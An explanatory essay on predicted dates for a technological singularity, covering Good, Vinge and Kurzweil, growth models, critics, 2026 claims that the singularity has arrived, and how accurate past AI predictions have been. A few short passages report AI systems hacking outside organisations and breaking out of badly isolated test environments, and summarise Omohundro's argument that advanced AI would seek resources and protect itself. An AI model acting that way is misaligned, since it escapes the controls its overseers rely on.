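# Predicted dates for a technological singularity, and whether unproven forecasts should guide research

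## What is the technological singularity, and what does the objection say?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that it leaves human intelligence far behind and breaks with earlier history. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function goes to infinity or has no value, and physics, where it is the centre of a black hole, at which the equations break down. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, and the word has remained in use. Since 1965 researchers and novelists have predicted dates for the event. A common objection is that nobody has proved these predictions, and that an unproven forecast is no basis for deciding what scientists should work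 on.

How good that answer is depends partly on what the date is a date for.

### Three ideas under one name

Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found three main groups among them: an intelligence explosion, a horizon past which nobody can predict, and a general acceleration of technology.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965 in a paper usually cited as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall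 far behind. This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement.

The argument has a gap. A machine may be good enough to improve on itself, but if each further improvement is harder than the last, the process dies out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, wrote in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that for the process to continue, each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) mainly disputes whether AI research meets that condition, and for how long.

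Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, focused more on what people would no longer be able to foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" and reported that novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully already could not see past it. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arrive by any of four routes, of which only the first is an AI project in the ordinary sense: a computer that wakes up, a large network that wakes up together with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human mind.

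The third version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides history into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil called this merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, though readers often take it to be the singularity itself. He said the singularity comes when machines that redesign themselves push technical progress beyond what an unenhanced human can follow, and he set it at 2045. The publisher's text for his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps that date but applies it to a slightly different event, the direct connection of brains to AI.

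These versions are compatible in their modest forms, but their strong forms contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can see past that arrival. It also contradicts Good, because on his view the curve should steepen once machines take over the design work.

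A date predicted for one version of the singularity therefore doesn't apply to the others. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was for greater-than-human intelligence by any of his four routes. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, found it unclear why an event should happen at that level, since the developments he expected in the early 2030s would be disruptive enough.

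None of the three is a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) either. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though authors set different thresholds. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, about fifteen years before his date for the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also distinguished the two steps, writing that human-level AI may come this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly after. Human-level AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion soon following.

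Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the second step further. AI could speed up the writing of AI software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays because each cycle only requires training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest because each cycle requires new factories. An explosion driven by software alone might therefore start well before one that needs new chips, and a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other. Some forecasters avoid these distinctions by dating a different event, the arrival of transformative AI. This means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Below, a "timing claim" means any statement about when one of these events will happen.

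### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments for a singularity rely on accelerating growth. Of the two relevant kinds of growth curve, only one implies a specific date.

Let I stand for machine intelligence, supposing that somebody can measure it, and let it start at 1. If it grows each year at a tenth of its current size, then

dI/dt = 0.1 I, which gives I(t) = e^(0.1t).

After ten years I is about 2.7. It doubles every 6.9 years and goes on doubling at that pace for ever. This is exponential growth. Now let the growth depend on the square of the current size:

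dI/dt = 0.1 I², which gives I(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. As year ten approaches, the denominator goes to zero and I goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and year ten is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
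| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

Both curves are cases of the equation X′ = gX^φ, which Sandberg discusses as a model of the growth of knowledge. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. At φ = 1 growth is exponential, below 1 it is slower, and above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time. If X starts at 1, that time is 1/(g(φ − 1)) years. With g at 0.1, the singularity comes at year 10 if φ = 2, year 20 if φ = 1.5, year 100 if φ = 1.1, and never if φ = 1. Deriving a date from such a model therefore requires a precise estimate of the exponent.

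No sensible person expects intelligence to become infinite. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the idea as unphysical. He answers that a curve can fit the data well for a long time and then stop applying, and that the point where it becomes infinite is a sign of a coming change of regime. That seems right, but the change may be no more dramatic than a slowdown in growth. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

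No year stands out on an exponential curve, so a forecaster has to pick a threshold to get a date from one, as Kurzweil did with his factor of a billion. Exponential growth can also be slower than people expect. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and one that grows at 2% a year takes almost 350 years.

### Reading a timeline

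Careful forecasters usually give a timeline rather than a single year. A timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by any given year. Three figures usually summarise it. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%.

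A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2086. This distribution is skewed because it cannot extend into the past but has a long tail into the future. Its 10%–90% interval reaches 13 years before the median and 41 years after it. If the distribution is lognormal (a common shape for waiting times) and starts in 2026, its mode is about 2034 and its mean about 2054.

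The forecaster considers 2034 the most likely year for AGI, but gives it a probability of only 3 or 4% and thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will come later. A journalist who asks only for the most likely year may print 2034 as the forecast. The years 2034, 2045 and 2054 are all valid one-number summaries of the same opinion, so two people who quote different ones may mistakenly believe they disagree. If 2045 passed without AGI, that would not refute the forecaster, who put half of the probability after that year.

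The forecast may also need to include some chance that AGI never arrives. Suppose the forecaster puts that chance at 20% and applies the same curve to the other 80%. The median moves to about 2051, and the chance of arrival no longer reaches 90% by any year.

Older predictions look less detailed than this. Good's "more probable than not" implies only a median date somewhere before the end of 2000. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which gives an interval without a probability.

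Giving a timeline also assumes that someone can specify the probability of each arrival date. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette wheel involves only ordinary risk, since everyone accepts the same odds. With the singularity, people dispute whether the exponent in the growth equation is above or below 1, what probability to give any particular decade, and whether arrival would bring a golden age or, as Vinge feared it might, human extinction. Planners have methods for such cases that do not start from an agreed forecast.

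### The objection as an argument

Put into premises, the unproven-forecast objection runs like this:

1. Nobody has proved any timing claim.
2. Research priorities should rest only on claims that somebody has proved.
3. So timing claims should have no influence on research priorities.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is close to trivial, because nobody can prove a forecast about an open question before its date. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which few people hold in so strict a form. Funders pay for drug trials, for example, precisely because nobody knows how they will turn out. The argument also applies, in a way its users may not intend, to the claim that there will be no singularity before 2100, since that is an unproven claim about timing too.

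But people who raise the objection usually mean something more modest. They might mean at least four things.

They might mean that the claim has not met its burden of proof, where "proof" means strong evidence. This is Thorstad's position. He says that the growth a singularity requires is so unusual that its advocates need to give many excellent reasons for believing in it, and that until they do, credence in a singularity (the degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should be low. He does not say that a singularity is physically impossible.

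A different objection concerns the probabilities themselves. Forecasters often estimate how likely an event is by counting how often it happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For a singularity, it is hard to say what the similar cases would be. On this view, nobody has a sound basis for giving any probability, whether it is "50% by 2045" or a confident 1%.

Others don't dispute the belief but object to acting on it. They may grant a decent chance of AGI within twenty years and still hold that research on it should wait until someone has shown that it is coming. The dispute is then about what would be lost by waiting, and above all about lead time, which is how long a piece of research takes to become useful.

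The last complaint is that attention is scarce. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's scientific society, that regretted a tendency to focus on radical long-term outcomes of AI at the expense of its other opportunities and problems. He also argues that the singularity hypothesis helped draw philanthropic money away from global health. This complaint compares research inspired by the hypothesis with other uses of attention and money, so the predicted date alone cannot settle it. People could accept or reject it whether they think a singularity likely or unlikely, depending on whether that research is useful and whether it takes resources from better work.

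### Four words that sound alike

Much of the objection's force comes from confusing "unproven" with other words, such as "improbable". An unproven claim can be very probable. Nobody can prove that the next roll of a fair die will not be a six, but the chance that it will not be is five in six. To show that a claim is improbable, a critic needs evidence against it or a reason to start from a low probability. Thorstad recognises this when he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability.

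Imprecision is different from error, and imprecise forecasts tend to be more likely to be true. "Some time this century" is more likely to be true than "in March 2041" because it covers more dates. A wide 80% interval may be inconvenient for a planner, but its width is not evidence of error. When the evidence is poor, a narrow interval is more suspect than a wide one.

A claim is untestable if no observation could count against it. Most dated predictions can be tested. The deadline for Good's was the end of the twentieth century, and the deadline for Vinge's is 2030. Probabilities are harder to test, because neither outcome would refute a forecaster who gave a 10% chance by 2032, but a long run of such forecasts can still show whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Claims that the singularity will come "soon", with neither a year nor a description of the event,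 are untestable. The critic's objection to them is fair, and a forecaster can meet it by naming an event and a year.

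## Who has put dates on the singularity, and how were the claims received?

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each named an event and a date, so critics had specific claims to dispute. Some critics have attacked the evidence for a date, others the meaning of the word "singularity", and others the motives of the people who use it.

### How they arrived at their dates

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most of the rest sketches how such a machine might represent meaning, recall information and imitate cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that fire together. He seems to have based his date on his judgement of how soon a design like this would succeed rather than on a trend, so critics had little to dispute except the design.

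Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast largely on that trend continuing until machines matched the brain. But nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. That put it between 2002 and 2032, close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

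If hardware doubles in power every two years, a thousandfold gap between computers and the brain closes by about 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap by about 2058, so the date depends on how much computing one believes neurons do. If the gap was ten-billionfold, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex machines, and the singularity might never come. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so hardware would first have to surpass the brain by a good margin.

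The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997). He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

Kurzweil extended the hardware trend back to about 1900, counting five computing technologies from electromechanical devices to integrated circuits. He argued that a new technology takes over whenever the old one reaches its limits, and he called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and working out how its parts function, with good models by the mid-2020s. Allowing a few more years, he arrived at 2029 for a machine that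 passes the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. He reached 2045 by extending the same curve to the threshold of a billion.

### Is the evidence good enough?

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They objected that his laws "are not physical laws" (passage reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). A pattern in past technology may stop at any time.

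Allen and Greaves's main argument concerned software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways programmers could get human-level software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought an adequate understanding unlikely by 2045 because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, a problem they called the complexity brake. Copying a brain would require the same understanding, since a scan shows where the parts are but not what they do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted their comparison with birds, whose anatomy alone would not tell an engineer how they fly. AI research did not seem close to building a mind from scratch, and they saw no sign of exponential progress there.

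In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer these criticisms. He argued that technology shows regularity across many competing projects, much as the laws of thermodynamics emerge from huge numbers of particles that nobody can predict individually. He also argued that the brain's initial design cannot be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome holds only about 50 million bytes once compressed. On software, he cited a planning problem on which better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speed-up over fifteen years, compared with about 1,000-fold from faster processors.

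The software example is the best of these answers, though it concerns one well-defined problem. The comparison with thermodynamics is weak because Kurzweil's history of computing contains only five technologies, too few to average out as the more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of gas do. The genome argument limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand. Allen and Greaves were no more rigorous. AI Impacts concluded that they had given too little support for anyone to judge their claims about the pace of research, and that settling the dispute would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Allen and Greaves also predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

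With hindsight, Kurzweil and his critics, Allen and Greaves, both paid too much attention to the brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from training large artificial neural networks, without any detailed model of human cognition. This is closest to building AI from scratch, which Allen and Greaves thought was far from success and which was not Kurzweil's main hope either.

The Australian economist John Quiggin conceded more to Kurzweil than Allen did. In *Singularity draft review*, written as John Q (2005), he accepted that computing power would probably keep growing and asked how that would affect the rest of the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price halves every two years for twenty years. If the elasticity stays at 1.5, total spending on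 computation rises 32-fold. At 0.5, spending falls to a thirty-second of what it was, and computing becomes a nearly free service in an otherwise unchanged economy. At exactly 1, spending stays the same, a case Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed that the true value was slightly above 1. At 1.1, spending would only double.

Quiggin was unconvinced, but thought that even a small probability of such rapid growth would be worth planning for. He has had little reason to revise the review, which he reprinted in 2012 as *Singularity review repost* and again in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applied the elasticity question to the AI boom. He thought it a little more plausible that AI would transform some fields,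 such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, but added that no one could tell for sure.

Vinge and Kurzweil may both be wrong, but neither has postponed his date, so the joke about fusion does not fit the best-known forecasts. In 1993 Vinge knew of the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, and he named calendar years so that his own forecast could not slide in this way. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was forty years away when Quiggin first reviewed him and is now nineteen years away.

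Other critics spoke for the AI profession. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported in their *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2009) that members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a "coming singularity". The members still favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. The short report gives little argument for the members' scepticism, so an outsider can use it only as testimony. Markoff (2016) wrote in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion.

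Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes that the event is remote and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later compared AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. His point was that the field is deliberately working towards human-level AI. That makes preparation seem more sensible, but it doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive.

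A year later, people disputed what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute founded by Paul Allen, asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) and reported that 92.5% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

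Allan Dafoe and Russell answered in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that "more than 25 years", the survey option Russell himself had chosen, does not mean "unforeseeable". They added that the case for concern had never depended on superintelligence being imminent. I think they were plainly right about the survey, because a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same option as one who expected it in 2300.

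### Has it already begun?

In 2026 several heads of AI companies moved from predicting the singularity to announcing it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Over the summer Elon Musk wrote that it had arrived, citing AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Within weeks Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar claim.

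It is hard to say what Elon Musk and Sam Altman were claiming, because news reports define the singularity differently. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the point beyond which people cannot predict the technology's progress, and either point could be reached without the other.

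The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, was that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the word. He then tried the usual definitions himself. One is technology beyond human control, but he argued that people can still switch the systems off. Another is merging with machines through brain implants, which he said nobody has done. Good's definition is a machine far beyond any human at every intellectual task. To test it, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and judged that current AI could do at most two of them.

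That count may already be out of date. By November the philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, could cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's model Claude. But Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so success in mathematics alone does not meet it. Marcus found Hassabis's "foothills" claim safer than the others. It is safer partly because it allows for the singularity to be a long way off.

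Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the idea of machines overtaking people. They argued that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a sound objection to reading a date off a curve labelled "intelligence". It is weaker against Good's argument, because his machine is better than people at everything and so would be ahead however the tasks were weighted. An intelligence explosion might not even require a machine that is better at everything, if AI became good enough at AI research.

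Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI speculative and "made up". Bostrom was more cautious, and compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing any change. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in 2026, but also a serious gap. Current systems do not keep learning from experience, so he likened working with one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

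Kurzweil had used the same horizon metaphor for another purpose in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that the singularity will always look near on an exponential curve. Kurzweil said that "singularity" referred to a horizon that is difficult to see past, not a point of infinity. That answers the complaint about infinity but not Kelly's argument.

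Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, repeated the point to Live Science in 2026: from any position on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. He is right, because an exponential curve has the same doubling time throughout, so feeling that we are at the bend is not evidence that we are. Doubling times that get shorter, as they do on a hyperbolic curve, would be better evidence that something unusual is happening, though a few shorter doublings could come from a burst of spending.

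Critics disputed whether Musk's examples were evidence of a singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacking on badly isolated test systems and saw no sign of superintelligence in it. Riemer and Peter likewise called the attack on the AI company Hugging Face a failure of OpenAI's security governance. These critics seem right that the hacking does not point to a singularity, since a system can break out of a badly isolated test environment without improving itself. Their explanations do not account for the mathematical results, but those results also fall well short of showing a runaway process.

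### Faith and motives

In *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that belief in the singularity resembles belief in miracles, because both concern important, unseen events that are remote in time. They found that neither pure reasoning nor empirical evidence supported belief in the singularity, and concluded that those who hold it are fideists, people who rest a belief on faith. They added that the singularity might still happen.

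The comparison with religion has lasted. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduced a conversation with Kelly about "singularities, raptures", and Kelly's refusal to believe in either heaven or hell. The resemblance alone shows very little. A warning about an asteroid also concerns a weighty, unseen future event, but astronomers can support it with measurements. A critic who calls belief in a singularity a matter of faith therefore still has to show that the arguments for it fail.

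Kurzweil hoped that technology would let people live indefinitely, and Quiggin noted with some amusement that Kurzweil was taking a vast range of pills to keep his body young in the meantime. Wishful thinking could have led him to predict earlier dates. Vinge, however, wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Their feelings don't affect when a machine will reach a given level of ability, and both men published their reasoning, so readers can check the trends without first working out either man's motives.

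Motives matter more when a claim comes without an argument. Marcus wrote that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and Crowcroft said that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense to keep the hype going. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the singularity has begun, and then hears an executive announce that it has. If the executive would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 60% likely if it were false, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 14%. If a more careful speaker, who would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 10% likely if it were false, made the same announcement, the estimate should rise to 50%. If the executive would be equally likely to say so either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

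The credence does not fall in any of these cases. A strong motive to exaggerate makes a person's word less reliable, but it is not evidence for the opposite claim. It is fair to mention the motive when it clearly favours one answer and listeners have to rely on that person's word, for instance about results from unreleased models. A record of failed promises is also relevant, and Marcus mentions Musk's promise of AGI by 2025.

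The test should apply to sceptics too. Huang sells chips to the AI industry, so critics could accuse him of denying the claim to calm regulators, but they could also have accused him of hype if he had endorsed it. The accusation is useless because it would fit either answer. Other people speak against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Giving up such a job is good evidence that he meant it, though sincere people can be wrong about dates.

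Williams considers himself a sceptic but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans. Many of them do not work for AI companies, and some have good forecasting records. He defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is progressing quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever brains do, but doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years.

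He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best of those arguments also concern only the speed and scale of AI's progress, not its direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual. A sceptic of this kind is therefore also making a claim about timing, with a later date, and needs evidence for it just as Kurzweil does.

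## How accurate have past predictions about AI been?

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and sceptics often point out that many of their deadlines, including Good's, have passed without it. Researchers have collected and graded these predictions several times. The record is poor, although one of the best-known findings about it came from a misread spreadsheet.

### Ninety-five predictions

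Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median respondent's answer in a survey. A few people had predicted something below human level or far above it, and he left their dates unchanged because the two groups were about the same size. Taking the midpoint can mislead. As AI Impacts later pointed out in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it puts "within about 100 years" and "in about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the two speakers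 probably mean much the same thing.

The predicted dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between predictions common and a standard deviation of 26 years even without the seven dates beyond 2100. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during that researcher's career.

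Another cynical explanation, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict a favourable technology for the latest date at which they could still be alive to enjoy it. Kevin Kelly generalised the law from the work of Pattie Maes of MIT, who in 1993 listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates fell at about the time each colleague would turn seventy. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, not much more than an even spread over sixty years would produce.

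That test counts only predicted dates close to the end of the predictor's life. AI Impacts used a broader test, checking whether older people predict shorter waits, as they should if the law is true. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. Maes may have been right about her colleagues, but the law doesn't hold for public predictions of AI.

### The mistake about experts

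Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and they repeated this in a follow-up two years later. They have since agreed that they made a mistake in this comparison, which had seemed to show that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and one of its labels was "expert authority". An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two other people appeared in both groups.

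Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, although both groups are small. We can't tell from this difference which group to trust, because people who work on AGI may understand it better, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it to succeed soon.

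### Which predictions get counted

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. The shorter list still omits most of what people believed, because it includes only what they chose to say in public. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. This may be because someone who expects AI in fifteen years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in eighty.

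The way people phrase their views can also distort a collection of predictions. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts (2015) noted that the collection recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't look like a date for AI.

Selection may also explain part of early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, and all six put AI less than thirty years away. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared them with a survey published in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. His 63 respondents gave a median of fifty years, a longer wait than most surveys give now. That figure is rough, because the questionnaire offered no option between twenty and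 fifty years, but it is far from wildly optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts objected that the comparison is biased. If forecasters in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 had divided evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and no AI had arrived by the end of 2010, three groups of ten-year predictions would have failed, along with two groups of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits had not changed. Failures that look like the whole set therefore suggest that habits have changed.

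A direct comparison avoids this problem. Predictions made before and after 2000 are similar in how far ahead they place AI. That is some evidence that forecasters weren't paying attention to what was happening in AI, but it is weaker than it seems. A forecaster in 1990 who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year would give a median arrival date twenty years away. If AI hasn't arrived by 2010 and she has learned nothing else, she can again give a median twenty years away without contradicting herself.

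### Experts, outsiders and Kurzweil

Predicted dates for AI are likely to be unreliable whoever gives them. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly with quick feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets feedback on the arrival date of a machine that has never existed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only money and hard work, which managers can often predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

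*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. The organisers were among the best-qualified people in the world and broke the problem into sensible parts, but they badly underestimated how hard it was. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI to alchemy and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He was largely right, and often for the right reasons, since he saw how hard it would be for computers to handle ambiguity and context.

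Readers at the time had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. Dreyfus then made the opposite mistake. He suggested that digital computers might be near their limits and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that both sides should have been less certain.

The other cases are harder to score. In his Chinese room argument, John Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding. The argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, but Searle was right to suspect that the symbol-based AI of 1980 was missing something. Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. According to the 2014 paper, his argument is more convincing as a warning about what could happen than as a prediction of what will.

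Unlike most forecasters, Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued that the predictions deserved checking because his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, but said they were hard to score. He counts 127 of 147 as correct (86%), including a dozen that were off by a year or two.

Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them, each in a random order. They told the volunteers to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong did the same for his predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the follow-up's results.

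| Volunteers' judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

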